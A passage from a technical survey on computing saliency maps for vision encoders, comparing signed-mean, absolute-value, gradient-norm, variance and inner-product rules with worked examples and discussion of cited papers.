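The average over all dimensions has become an inverted copy of the single dimension that the network scales down. A similar problem could arise in real models. While training their largest DINOv3 models, Siméoni and colleagues found that a few dimensions of the patch vectors reached extremely large values across all patches and images. Deleting these dimensions after training hardly changed the model's performance, which suggests that they carry mostly trivial signals. The final layer normalisation learns to scale them down substantially, but in the signed mean, a gain far below average gives a dimension a large negative weight. DINOv3's other gains also differ from one another, so its map will not reduce to a single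 dimension, but uninformative dimensions may influence the map far more than they influence anything the encoder is used for.

*Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) compares the patch vectors before and after the final layer normalisation for about ten families of vision transformers, including CLIP, MAE, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The normalisation strongly affected how well the vectors could divide an image into regions without labels, most of all for DINOv3, and modestly affected how well they could match points between images. The paper leaves open why DINOv3 is so sensitive. Anyone who publishes a gradient map for a transformer should at least state whether they took $h$ before or after the final layer normalisation.

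### How much real dimensions disagree

Cancellation matters only if the dimensions of trained encoders often respond to a pixel with opposite signs. The closest thing to a measurement of this is the variance score that Bertolini and colleagues devised to test how much the maps of different dimensions overlap. They compute a map for each dimension, merge its channels, and normalise it to values between 0 and 1. They then take the variance of these values across the dimensions at each position and average the variances over the image. The variance of values between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which it reaches only if half of the values are 0 and the other half are 1.

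They applied the score to three classifiers trained on ImageNet, taking the last convolutional or pooling layer as the representation:

| Encoder | Dimensions | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 2,048 | close to 1/4 | close to 1/4 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | close to 1/4 | close to 1/4 |
| AlexNet | 9,216 | about 75% of 1/4 | far lower than untrained |

At face value, the dimensions of Inception V3 and ResNet18 disagree about as much as they can. Bertolini and colleagues attribute AlexNet's drop to its very large representation, which they expect to contain redundant dimensions. That is plausible, but AlexNet also has a different architecture, and one network is not enough to separate the two causes.

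The procedure weakens the result considerably. Before computing the variance, Bertolini and colleagues rounded every normalised value to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5, so the variance depends only on which side of the cut each value fell. If a share $q$ of the dimensions has the value 1 at some position, the variance there is $q(1-q)$. A score close to 1/4 then means that about half of the dimensions were above the cut at a typical position, and untrained AlexNet's score would correspond to about a quarter or three quarters of them.

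Suppose the normalisation stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. In the four-pixel example, dimension 1 has the gradients (4, 1, 1, 0), which become (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and, after rounding, (1, 0, 0, 0). Dimension 2, with (−4, 1, 1, 0), becomes (0, 1, 1, 0.8) and then (0, 1, 1, 1). Dimension 3 ends up the same as dimension 1, and dimension 4 the same as dimension 2. Every pixel then has two ones and two zeros, so every pixel scores exactly 1/4, including pixel 2, on which all four dimensions agree, and pixel 4, which affects none of them.

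A score near the maximum is compatible with strong cancellation, but it can also arise from maps that are mostly close to zero, where rounding turns negligible differences into complete disagreement. Untrained Inception V3 and ResNet18 networks, with random weights, scored close to 1/4, so a high score doesn't show that training has given the dimensions different roles. Bertolini and colleagues also multiplied the gradients by a layer's activations, and mostly looked at hidden layers instead of pixels. Their score doesn't measure how much of a pixel's influence cancels in the signed mean of a real encoder. Splitting $\lVert c_p \rVert^2$ into its two parts would measure that directly.

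There is slightly better evidence that disagreement between dimensions is useful. Bertolini and colleagues trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits, with a classifier attached, and rewarded a high variance score during training. The best setting raised accuracy from 93.7% to 94.8% with three dimensions and from 97.7% to 98.0% with ten. These are averages of four runs, and the gains are about as large as the spread between runs.

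### Whether single-dimension maps contain anything worth saving

Crabbé and van der Schaar are less concerned about adding maps together. They conclude that a weighted sum loses no interpretable information specific to a single dimension, because the separate maps of the small autoencoders described earlier were already hard to read.

They also measured how many dimensions respond to each pixel. For a given pixel, let $p_j$ be the share of dimension $j$ in the total of the absolute importance scores. The entropy

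$$-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

is 0 if a single dimension responds to the pixel, and reaches its maximum, $\ln D$, if all respond equally. Stronger pressure towards separate dimensions lowered the entropy, with rank correlations of −0.56 for digits and −0.76 for simple shapes. Yet it stayed fairly close to its maximum, which is about 1.1 for the three dimensions of the digit networks and 1.8 for the six of the shape networks. Most pixels thus influence several dimensions at once.

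This supports their conclusion about readability, but it doesn't rule out cancellation. Cancellation requires several dimensions to respond to the same pixel, and high entropy shows that they do. Because the entropy uses absolute values, it cannot show whether the signs of their derivatives agree. In the four-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 both have the maximum entropy of $\ln 4$, but the signed mean is zero for only one of them.

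The argument also addresses only the loss of information about which dimension responded to a pixel. Merging maps always hides this, which matters little to users if the dimensions have no readable meaning. The signed mean can hide that any dimension responded at all, and this affects even a user who only wants to know where in the photograph the influence lies. Crabbé and van der Schaar's conclusion is about a sum weighted by the components of the representation, and it does not automatically extend to the plain average.

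Even the claim about readability may not hold for large encoders. Autoencoders with three or six dimensions have to pack everything about an image into a few numbers, so each number has to respond to many pixels. An encoder with thousands of dimensions can have more specialised ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies units of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. It scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In a test with 71 people and 1,000 comparisons between pairs of units, the score and the human judgements agreed little more often than chance when two units had similar scores (56%), but always when the scores were furthest apart. So people can tell units with a clear theme from units without one. The sample included units from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks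 that re-express a representation through a larger set of rarely active features, so we can't tell from this test how many of CLIP's own dimensions have a clear theme. Even if the images that activate a unit share a theme, its gradient map may still be unreadable.

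## Combining gradients by absolute value, norm or variance

Derivatives with opposite signs can cancel when added. Taking the absolute value or square of each derivative first prevents this, but it also rules out computing the map with a single backward pass.

### The three rules on the four-pixel example

With $S_p$ for the signed mean at pixel value $p$, the mean absolute value, the gradient norm and the variance are

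$$A_p = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d |J_{dp}|, \qquad N_p = \sqrt{\sum_d J_{dp}^2}, \qquad V_p = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d (J_{dp} - S_p)^2$$

On the running example they give these scores:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient norm | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel 1, which scores 0 under the signed mean, ranks highest under all three rules. The gradient norm is the easiest of the three to interpret. It is the length of the column $c_p$, so it measures how far the representation moves per unit of change in the pixel, regardless of direction.

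The mean absolute value also depends on how many dimensions the change in $h$ is spread across. A fifth pixel with the column (8, 0, 0, 0) would move $h$ exactly as far as pixel 1 does, since both columns have norm 8, but its mean absolute value would be 2 instead of 4. With 2,048 dimensions, this difference can reach a factor of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, in favour of pixels that affect every dimension a little.

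The variance is stranger. Multiplying out the square in its definition gives

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d J_{dp}^2 = S_p^2 + V_p$$

So the mean of the squared derivatives, $N_p^2/D$, is the sum of the squared signed mean and the variance. For pixels 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 0 + 16, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1. This is the earlier split of $\lVert c_p \rVert^2$ divided by $D$, so the variance is $\lVert r_p \rVert^2/D$, where $r_p$ is the part of the column that does not affect the signed mean. The variance does not depend on the rest of the column, so a pixel that raises all the components by the same amount scores 0, however large the amount.

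This blind spot may rarely matter in a large encoder. If all the derivatives at a pixel have size $a$ and 55% of them are positive, the squared mean is $0.01a^2$ and the variance is $0.99a^2$, so the variance nearly equals the squared norm divided by $D$. The two differ substantially only when a strong majority of the derivatives share a sign. For example, if 90% are positive, the variance falls to $0.36a^2$.

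Bertolini and colleagues, who proposed the variance rule, use the sample variance, which divides by $D-1$ where the formula above divides by $D$. They therefore give the variance of {−1, 1, 0, 0} as 2/3 instead of 1/2, and that of {1, 1, 1, 0} as 1/4 instead of 3/16. With 2,048 dimensions, the two versions differ by a factor of 2048/2047 at every pixel, so the choice has no visible effect on a map.

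### Pairing a rule for channels with a rule for dimensions

Bertolini and colleagues apply these rules to the layers of a network, counting the input image as a layer with three channels. They start from the gradient of each component of $h$ with respect to a layer's activations. As with colours, one rule merges the channels and another then merges the dimensions. If the layer's grid is coarser than the image, they enlarge the result by treating each value as one big square pixel. They also mention a smoother alternative, which spreads each value out with a Gaussian kernel. In place of plain gradients, they also try gradients multiplied by activations, and Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's channels by their average gradients.

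Each merging step can use the mean, the mean absolute value or the variance, which makes nine pairs. The gradient norm is not on their list. They recommend some pairs for particular purposes:

| Channels | Dimensions | Their advice | Score if all derivatives double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Variance | Finds the features that dominate the representation | 4 times |
| Variance | Absolute | The same | 4 times |
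| Absolute | Absolute | Finds what the representation does not capture | 2 times |
| Mean | Mean | For a later task, when signs matter | 2 times |
| Variance | Variance | Often too sparse | 16 times |

The last column explains some of their advice, though it is not part of that advice. Variance squares its inputs, so applying it twice raises them to the fourth power. A spot with derivatives half as large as the strongest then gets a sixteenth of the top score and is barely visible in the map.

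The reason for using absolute values twice is that the score is then 0 only if every derivative is 0. In the example, pixel 4 is the only pixel that has no effect on the encoder's output, and the only one with a score of 0. The gradient norm is also 0 only if every derivative is 0, so it would work equally well here.

Pairs with one variance step need more care, because taking absolute values before the variance over the dimensions changes what the variance measures. In the four-pixel example, which has a single grey channel, pixel 1's derivatives become 4, 4, 4 and 4, and their variance is 0. Every other pixel also has four equal magnitudes, so the whole map is blank. Without the signs, the variance no longer reflects the disagreement between +4 and −4, only how unevenly a place affects the dimensions. That unevenness may well be what "dominant features" look like in practice, but recovering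 what cancelled in the signed mean requires keeping the signs until the variance step.

The reverse order has a similar problem at the pixels. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 2, 2 and 2, their variance is 0, so a place where the encoder responds only to brightness gets a score of 0. This is less likely in a hidden layer, which has hundreds of channels. Bertolini and colleagues based their recommendations on looking at maps, mostly from hidden layers, and did not test whether one pair locates important regions better than another.

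### Squaring makes a map look sparser

Bertolini and colleagues favor the variance because they want sparse maps that pick out a few regions, and they find the mean absolute value too dense. They measure sparsity by rescaling the finished map to run from 0 to 1 and taking its average, so a lower average means a sparser map. On an example photograph, the variance gave a sparser map than the mean absolute value at every layer they show.

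They also offer a short proof. Take values $x$ between 0 and 1, for which $x^2 \le x$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[x] = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - \mathbb{E}[x]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[x]$$

and so the variance at any place is at most the mean absolute value there. The inequality is correct, but it isn't about sparsity as they measure it. Halving every score in a map also makes every score smaller, and after stretching, the map is exactly what it was before.

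The variance map can be denser than the mean map even when the inequality holds at every pixel. Suppose one pixel has the values (1, 1, 1, 1), two pixels have (0, 0, 0, 1) each, and a fourth has only zeros. The means are (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which average 0.375. The variances are (0, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0), which stretch to (0, 1, 1, 0). The stretched values average 0.5.

Variance differs from the mean absolute value in two ways, since it squares the derivatives and it removes their mean. The four-pixel example allows us to apply these changes separately:

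| Rule | Scores | Average after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation (mean removed, square root taken) | (4, 0, 1, 0) | 0.313 |
| Mean of squares (mean kept) | (16, 1, 1, 0) | 0.281 |
| Variance | (16, 0, 1, 0) | 0.266 |

Here, squaring the gradients without subtracting their mean accounts for most of the figure obtained with the variance. It should account for nearly all of it in an encoder with thousands of dimensions and a fairly even mix of positive and negative gradients, because the mean is then close to zero.

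Suppose the derivatives at each pixel follow a normal distribution around 0, and pixels differ only in the standard deviation $s$. For 2,048 dimensions, the mean absolute value is then about $0.80s$, the gradient norm about $45s$ and the variance about $s^2$. After stretching, the first two maps are practically identical and the variance map is their square. The variance of the magnitudes, used in the recommended pair, is about $0.36s^2$, so after stretching it gives the same map as the variance.

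Squaring makes the bright spots stand out more but does not change the order of the pixels, so the top 5% of pixels stay the same. It would be fairer to compare the standard deviation with the mean absolute value, because any remaining difference in sparsity would then come from the derivatives rather than from squaring.

### The same example on other axes

The signed mean changed completely when the axes of the representation changed. The table below shows the same test for all four rules. One column reverses the signs of dimensions 2 and 4, as before. The other uses a rotation in which each new component is half a signed sum of the old ones: $(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)/2$, $(h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4)/2$, $(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)/2$ and $(h_1-h_2-h_3+h_4)/2$. On these axes, pixel 1 affects only the second component, pixel 2 only the first and pixel 3 only the third.

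| Rule | Original axes | Dimensions 2 and 4 reversed | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Mean absolute value | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Gradient norm | (8, 2, 2, 0) | (8, 2, 2, 0) | (8, 2, 2, 0) |
| Variance | (16, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (12, 0.75, 0.75, 0) |

Variance does badly with reversed signs. Pixel 1 goes from the highest score to 0, because its four derivatives now agree.

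The mean absolute value ignores sign flips, and the rotation only halves it everywhere, which stretching would undo. The uniform halving is luck, because a rotation can also change which pixel scores higher. Suppose there are two dimensions and two pixels, with columns (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.2). Their mean absolute values are 1 and 1.2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the columns (1.41, 1.41) and (1.70, 0) up to sign, so the mean absolute values become 1.41 and 0.85, and the first pixel now scores higher. The norms stay at 2 and 1.70.

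Only the gradient norm is the same under every orthogonal transformation. If $Q$ is the matrix of the transformation, then $Q^\top Q$ is the identity and

$$\lVert Q c_p \rVert^2 = c_p^\top Q^\top Q\, c_p = \lVert c_p \rVert^2$$

A rule that scores each pixel from its own column alone and meets the requirement of Crabbé and van der Schaar must give equal scores to columns of equal norm, because some orthogonal transformation takes any column to any other column of the same norm. The score can be the norm or a function of it, such as its square, but it can't depend on anything else about the column.

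The norm extends to colour without a further choice. Each pixel has three columns in the Jacobian, one per colour, and the usual extension takes the square root of the sum of all $3D$ squared derivatives (the Frobenius norm of these columns). For the two-dimensional encoder from earlier, with colour derivatives (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 2) at some pixel, this gives $\sqrt{9+9+4} \approx 4.7$, whether we sum over colours or dimensions first.

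The norm can be computed from the gradients of either $h$ or $h/\lVert h \rVert$. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of $h$, so in a system that compares images this way, a pixel that only makes $h$ longer should score 0. Scaling $h$ to unit length before differentiating ensures this, because it removes the part of each column of the Jacobian that points along $h$ and divides the rest by $\lVert h \rVert$.

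### Fewer passes with random weights

Computing any of the three rules exactly takes $D$ backward passes. A program can avoid storing the full table, which would take 1.2 gigabytes of memory, by processing one row at a time and keeping running totals of the derivatives, their absolute values and their squares. These totals give the signed mean and the other three maps. The main obstacle is computation time. Bertolini and colleagues used the variance of the maps as a training signal for a small autoencoder with ten dimensions, and an epoch took 22 seconds instead of 12, even though they computed the variance only on every twentieth batch.

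For the gradient norm there is a cheaper way. Draw $D$ random weights $v_d$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and run one backward pass on the weighted sum $v^\top h$. The result at pixel $p$ is $g_p = v^\top c_p$, and on average its square is the squared norm:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_p^2] = c_p^\top\, \mathbb{E}[v v^\top]\, c_p = \lVert c_p \rVert^2$$

In the four-pixel example the weights (1, −1, 0.5, 0.5) give $g = (8, 1, -1, 0)$ and the squares (64, 1, 1, 0), where the true squared norms are (64, 4, 4, 0). Other draws would overshoot at pixels 2 and 3, and the average settles down:

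```
total = 0
repeat k times:
    v = D random numbers from a standard normal distribution
    g = gradient(sum(v * f(x)), with respect to x)
    total = total + g * g
N = sqrt(total / k)        # for colour images, sum over colours first
```

The relative error of the squared norm after $k$ passes is about $\sqrt{2/k}$, and that of the norm itself about half as much:

| Passes | Error of squared norm | Error of norm |
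|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 16% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 3% | 1.6% |

For ResNet-50, the exact norm takes 2,048 passes, so 200 passes with random weights take about a tenth of the compute. Random weights save compute only below 2,048 passes, so they make sense only when an error of several per cent is acceptable.

The error may also appear as texture in the map. This happens when pixels change $h$ in unrelated directions, because their errors are then independent and neighbouring pixels with equal norms get visibly different scores. If all pixels change $h$ in the same direction, a single draw of $v$ multiplies every score by the same factor, so one pass gives the right map after stretching.

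Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use this estimate to measure how different two images look. For a small DINOv2 encoder with 384 output components, they estimate the average of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the vector of one image patch early in the network. They too square before averaging so that opposite signs don't cancel. Eight passes for each of 400 image crops took 35 seconds on one GPU. Fresh runs with new crops and weights differed from the original matrix by 8.4%. Saini and colleagues can use so few passes because they average over every patch of every crop. Eight passes would be far too few for a map of one photograph, where the squared norm would be off by 50%.

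The same is true of an older use of the trick. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) adds the squared norm of the entire Jacobian to a classifier's training objective, to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. An earlier algorithm for computing this norm required more computation as the number of classes grew. With random weights, one pass per image was enough to match the exact method's accuracy on handwritten digits. But the objective needs only one number per image, and training averages it over many images.

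*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) lists two versions of the estimate, one with random weights on the outputs and one with a random change to the input. Only the first can produce a saliency map. The second mixes the Jacobian columns of all the pixels, so it gives the norm of the whole Jacobian but not how that norm is distributed over the image.

Variance takes one more line of code. Subtracting the average of each draw of $v$ from its entries makes the weights sum to zero. This removes the all-ones direction, so the mean of $g_p^2$ becomes $\lVert r_p \rVert^2 = D\,V_p$. The mean absolute value needs different random weights because it isn't a sum of squares. If the weights come from a Cauchy distribution, the median of $|g_p|$ over many passes approaches the sum of the absolute derivatives. The median's relative error after $k$ passes is about $1.6/\sqrt{k}$,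 or 11% for 200 passes, roughly twice the error of the norm.

### Jacobian norms as maps in recent work

The finance paper *When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear recent example of a gradient norm map for a vision encoder. It forecasts a stock's return by drawing the stock's last 20 trading days as a chart and finding the most similar past charts. The encoder is also the small DINOv2 model, and its 384-component output is scaled to unit length before the Frobenius norm of the gradients is taken at each pixel. The paper then averages the maps of 100 charts, which is possible because every chart has the same layout, with time running from left to right.

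For Meta's original encoder, trained on general photographs, the norm map spreads over all 20 days. A second map, which shows the pixels that change a chart's similarity to randomly chosen past charts, concentrates on the most recent day. This contrast shows a limit of the norm, which counts movement of $h$ in every direction, including directions that barely affect the comparison with a typical chart. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on stock returns, both maps concentrated on the most recent days and the trading volume.

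They also rearranged the charts to see which days the forecasts depended on. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to its variability:

| Encoder | Norm map | Last five days shuffled | Earlier three blocks of five days reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 20 days | −6% | −30% |
| Fine-tuned | Most recent days and volume | −31% | −6% |

The norm maps fit these results well. This is a coarse test because it only identifies which part of the chart matters, and it concerns the forecasts rather than the representation itself. Still, a map unrelated to the encoder's behaviour would be unlikely to shift in the right direction after fine-tuning.

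In a photograph, the norm can be high where there is no object. Saini and colleagues divided a test photograph into 234 cells, added faint striped patterns to each, and measured how far the early patch vectors moved along the 64 directions that most affect the encoder's output. The vectors were 2.3 times as sensitive to patterns in the smoothest quarter of the photograph as in the most textured quarter, and the rank correlation between sensitivity and local contrast was −0.86. People also find faint patterns harder to see on a busy background. If the final representation behaves the same way, a norm map could give a plain wall a higher score than the dog in front of it. That score would correctly measure sensitivity, but most readers would think it was a mistake.

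The norm also applies only to very small changes. *How Local Is Local Enough?* tested how well the Jacobian predicts the change in $h$ when every pixel changes slightly at random. For seven trained encoders, the prediction was off by more than 10% in squared length or direction once the typical change per pixel value reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.05 grey levels out of 255 (CLIP) to 0.31 (DINOv2). Rounding an image to whole grey levels introduces an error of about 0.29 levels. The experiment did not change pixels one at a time, so it did not measure how large a change to a single pixel can be before the norm mispredicts its effect.

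It found that, according to the Jacobian, the most effective pattern of pixel changes moves the representation roughly 130 to 220 times as far as a random pattern of the same size. A norm map can't show such patterns because it scores each pixel as if the others stayed fixed.

*Poppy* (2026) reverses the usual map by showing which outputs respond to one chosen input pixel. The network it studies estimates the direction the visible surface faces at every pixel. For each output pixel, *Poppy* takes the Frobenius norm of a 3 × 3 block of derivatives (three output numbers by three input colours) and draws the norms as an image. Because there is only one input pixel, this needs only three passes of forward-mode differentiation. An encoder's output has no such spatial layout, so this shortcut does not help with maps of a representation.

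### Showing dimensions as colours

When a representation has very few dimensions, their gradients don't need to be merged. In *Few-Shot Keypoint Detection as Task Adaptation via Latent Embeddings*, Vecerik, Kay and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find a marked point on an object, such as the heel of a shoe, in new camera views, so that a robot can grasp it there. Part of the network describes the point with a vector of only four numbers. To see what affects this vector, they computed the gradients of its first three components and displayed them as the red, green and blue of one image. On computer-generated images, the colours gathered along the outline of the shoe, which suggested to them that the network relies more on shape than on texture.

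Unlike every rule above, a picture like this shows how a place's effect is divided among the three components. A place that affects all three equally looks grey or white, and a place that affects only one has a pure colour. If the picture shows magnitudes, the signs are still missing. In the four-pixel example, pixels 2 and 3 would be the same dark grey, although they push dimension 3 in opposite directions.

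Vecerik and colleagues had to leave out one of four components. For an encoder with 2,048 dimensions, someone would first have to choose three dimensions or three weighted sums of dimensions. Each weighted sum takes only one backward pass, but the colours then depend on the weights.

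## Weighting each dimension by the image's own representation

The exact gradient norm takes 2,048 backward passes for ResNet-50. A weighted sum of the per-dimension gradients takes only one, but it requires a choice of weights. Crabbé and van der Schaar weight each dimension by its value in the image's representation, and call this approach label-free feature importance.

### From class probabilities to an inner product

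The idea starts with classifiers, where people usually explain only the most probable class. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest adding up the maps of all classes, each weighted by its predicted probability. A picture that a network rates as 60% dog and 40% cat would get 0.6 times the dog map plus 0.4 times the cat map. Putting the components of $h$ in place of the probabilities gives

$$S = \sum_{d} h_d \, \nabla f_d(x) = J^\top h$$

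To use the same weights with other attribution methods, they turn the sum into an explanation target. Compute $h = f(x)$ once and keep it fixed, and let $\tilde x$ be an image that can vary. The target is the inner product

$$g(\tilde x) = \langle h, f(\tilde x) \rangle = \sum_d h_d \, f_d(\tilde x)$$

and its gradient at $\tilde x = x$ is $J^\top h$. This works for any method that is linear, meaning that the map of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their maps. Plain gradients are linear if absolute values come last. Guided backpropagation is not.

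```
h = f(x)
w = fixed copy of h              # no gradient flows through w
S = gradient(sum(w * f(x)), with respect to x)
```

Without the fixed copy, the program would differentiate $\sum_d f_d(x)^2$, the squared length of the representation, and the result would be $2J^\top h$. So

$$J^\top h = \tfrac{1}{2} \nabla \lVert f(x) \rVert^2$$

and the map shows which pixels make the representation longer or shorter. For plain gradients, forgetting the fixed copy only doubles every score. It does more harm in methods that take gradients at other images, because the target there becomes $\lVert f(\tilde x) \rVert^2$ instead of $\langle h, f(\tilde x) \rangle$.

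Suppose the four-pixel encoder gives the representation $h = (3, 1, 2, 1)$. Pixel 1 has the derivatives (4, −4, 4, −4), so its score is 12 − 4 + 8 − 4 = 12. The map is (12, 7, 1, 0). Pixel 1's derivatives cancel in the signed mean, but here it has the highest score because the dimensions it raises have larger values than the ones it lowers. With $h = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, its derivatives would cancel again.

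### Changing the axes leaves the map alone

If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ transforms every representation, the target becomes

$$\langle Qh, Qf(\tilde x) \rangle = h^\top Q^\top Q f(\tilde x) = \langle h, f(\tilde x) \rangle$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The target is the same function as before, so any method whose scores depend only on the function, and not on how the network computes it, returns the same map. Plain gradients are such a method. The example confirms this for the sign flips and the rotation used earlier:

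| Axes | $h$ | $J^\top h$ | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 2, 1) | (12, 7, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dimensions 2 and 4 reversed | (3, −1, 2, −1) | (12, 7, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rotated | (3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (12, 7, 1, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The gradient norm was the only invariant choice among rules that use only a pixel's own column of the Jacobian. $J^\top h$ is also invariant, because it takes the dot product of that column with $h$, and the two rotate together.

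The map is not invariant to shifts of the representation. Subtracting 2 from every component of every representation leaves all distances between images unchanged, so a program that clusters images by distance would form the same groups. But $h$ becomes (1, −1, 0, −1) and the map becomes (12, −1, 1, 0), so pixel 2 drops from 7 to −1. The weights depend on the representation's zero point, and a dimension that is large for every image gets a large weight even if it doesn't help tell images apart. The few extremely large dimensions in DINOv3's patch vectors would cause this problem if one took the vectors before the final layer normalisation.

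### Inactive units and completeness

Crabbé and van der Schaar justify using $h_d$ as a weight on the grounds that more active neurons should count for more. A ReLU that is inactive for an image outputs 0, so it gets no weight.

The first half of this argument adds little for plain gradients. If a ReLU outputs 0 because its input is negative, its gradient is also 0, so it drops out of any weighted sum anyway. The weights do matter for inactive units in methods that take gradients at other images, where the same unit may be active. The argument also requires an encoder in which an output of 0 means the unit is inactive. The encoder for handwritten digits in Crabbé and van der Schaar's own experiments ends in a linear layer with four outputs and no ReLU, so 0 is an ordinary value there and doesn't mean that a unit is inactive.

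Their other argument is completeness. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the target's value at the image minus a constant that does not depend on the pixel. At $\tilde x = x$ the target equals $\langle h, h \rangle$, so for a complete method

$$\sum_p S_p = \lVert h \rVert^2 - b_0$$

where $b_0$ is that constant. Plain gradients are not complete. In the example their scores add up to 20, while $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is 15, and nothing ties the two numbers together. Completeness is also worth less here than for a classifier. Scores that add up to a probability of 0.9 divide a quantity that the user already cares about, whereas few users have a reason to care about a squared length of 15.

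### Where the gradient vanishes

Cosine similarity may seem a better target than the inner product, since most retrieval systems use it. The target would then be

$$s(\tilde x) = \frac{\langle h, f(\tilde x) \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert f(\tilde x) \rVert}$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues use this similarity in their masking method, where it works because the masked images differ from the original. It fails with plain gradients. Cosine similarity is never greater than 1 and equals 1 at $\tilde x = x$, so the original image maximizes the target and the gradient is zero at every pixel. The squared distance $\lVert f(\tilde x) - h \rVert^2$ also has zero gradient there because the original image minimizes it.

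Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a formula that shows how the gradient fades. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $f(\tilde x)$ and $h$, the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to $f(\tilde x)$ has the size

$$\frac{\sin \varphi}{\lVert f(\tilde x) \rVert}$$

and it is at right angles to $f(\tilde x)$. At the image itself $\varphi = 0$, so there is nothing for backpropagation to send down to the pixels.

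In practice the map may not look blank, because rounding errors leave tiny values at many pixels, and a plotting program that stretches the map from its lowest to its highest value will make them visible. Printing the largest score before looking at the map helps to catch this. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network while keeping its total constant. Normalisation layers can drive that total to zero, but the resulting map still has a highest point and can pass a test of whether that point lies on the object.

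The inner product has the same problem whenever $h$ has a fixed length, because $J^\top h$ is half the gradient of the squared length of $h$. Some encoders scale their output to unit length as a last step, which makes the map exactly zero. The fix is to take $h$ from before that step or use a different target.

Layer normalisation comes close to fixing the length too. The normalised components $n_d$ have squares that add up to $D$ (apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$), so with equal gains and no biases every representation has the same length. For the gains 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8 and no biases,

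$$\lVert h \rVert^2 = 4.08 + 0.42\,n_1^2 - 0.02\,n_2^2 - 0.02\,n_3^2 - 0.38\,n_4^2$$

The map therefore depends almost entirely on dimensions 1 and 4, as the signed mean did. Trained biases change the weights, but these biases are network parameters and don't depend on the image. This makes label-free importance with plain gradients a poor choice for many vision transformers.

The effect of a pixel on self-similarity has not disappeared. It shows up in the second derivative. If $u$ is the representation scaled to unit length, then changing pixel value $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ gives

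$$s \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_p} \right\rVert^2$$

The norm on the right is the gradient norm of the unit-length representation. Computing it as described in the previous section gives a local map of self-similarity.

### Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

Another way out is to take gradients at images where the similarity is not yet at its maximum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with functions that level off, like the capped sum of two inputs in the first section. In their one-input version, the output rises with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at an input of 2 is 0. They choose a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

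$$\mathrm{IG}_p = (x_p - x'_p) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_p}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For the one-input function and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the function. In general, the scores add up to $g(x) - g(x')$, a property called completeness.

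Integrated gradients also make self-similarity usable. Suppose an encoder maps a single pixel to two dimensions, $f(\tilde x) = (1, \tilde x)$, and the image has $x = 1$, so that $h = (1, 1)$. The derivative of the cosine similarity between $f(\tilde x)$ and $h$ is 0.71 at the black baseline $\tilde x = 0$, 0.25 halfway and 0 at the image. The plain gradient therefore gives the pixel a score of 0, while integrated gradients give it 0.29, the amount by which the similarity rises from 0.71 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

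The gradients close to the image contribute almost nothing here, so the map depends mostly on how the encoder behaves at points nearer the baseline. With a black baseline, those points are darkened copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The inner product avoids this weakness because its gradient need not shrink near the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, and they recommend checking the sum each time. Even 300 backward passes are far fewer than the full Jacobian of ResNet-50 requires. The same check also works for representations, where the sum should be $\lVert h \rVert^2 - \langle h, f(x') \rangle$ for the inner product and $1 - s(x')$ for cosine similarity.

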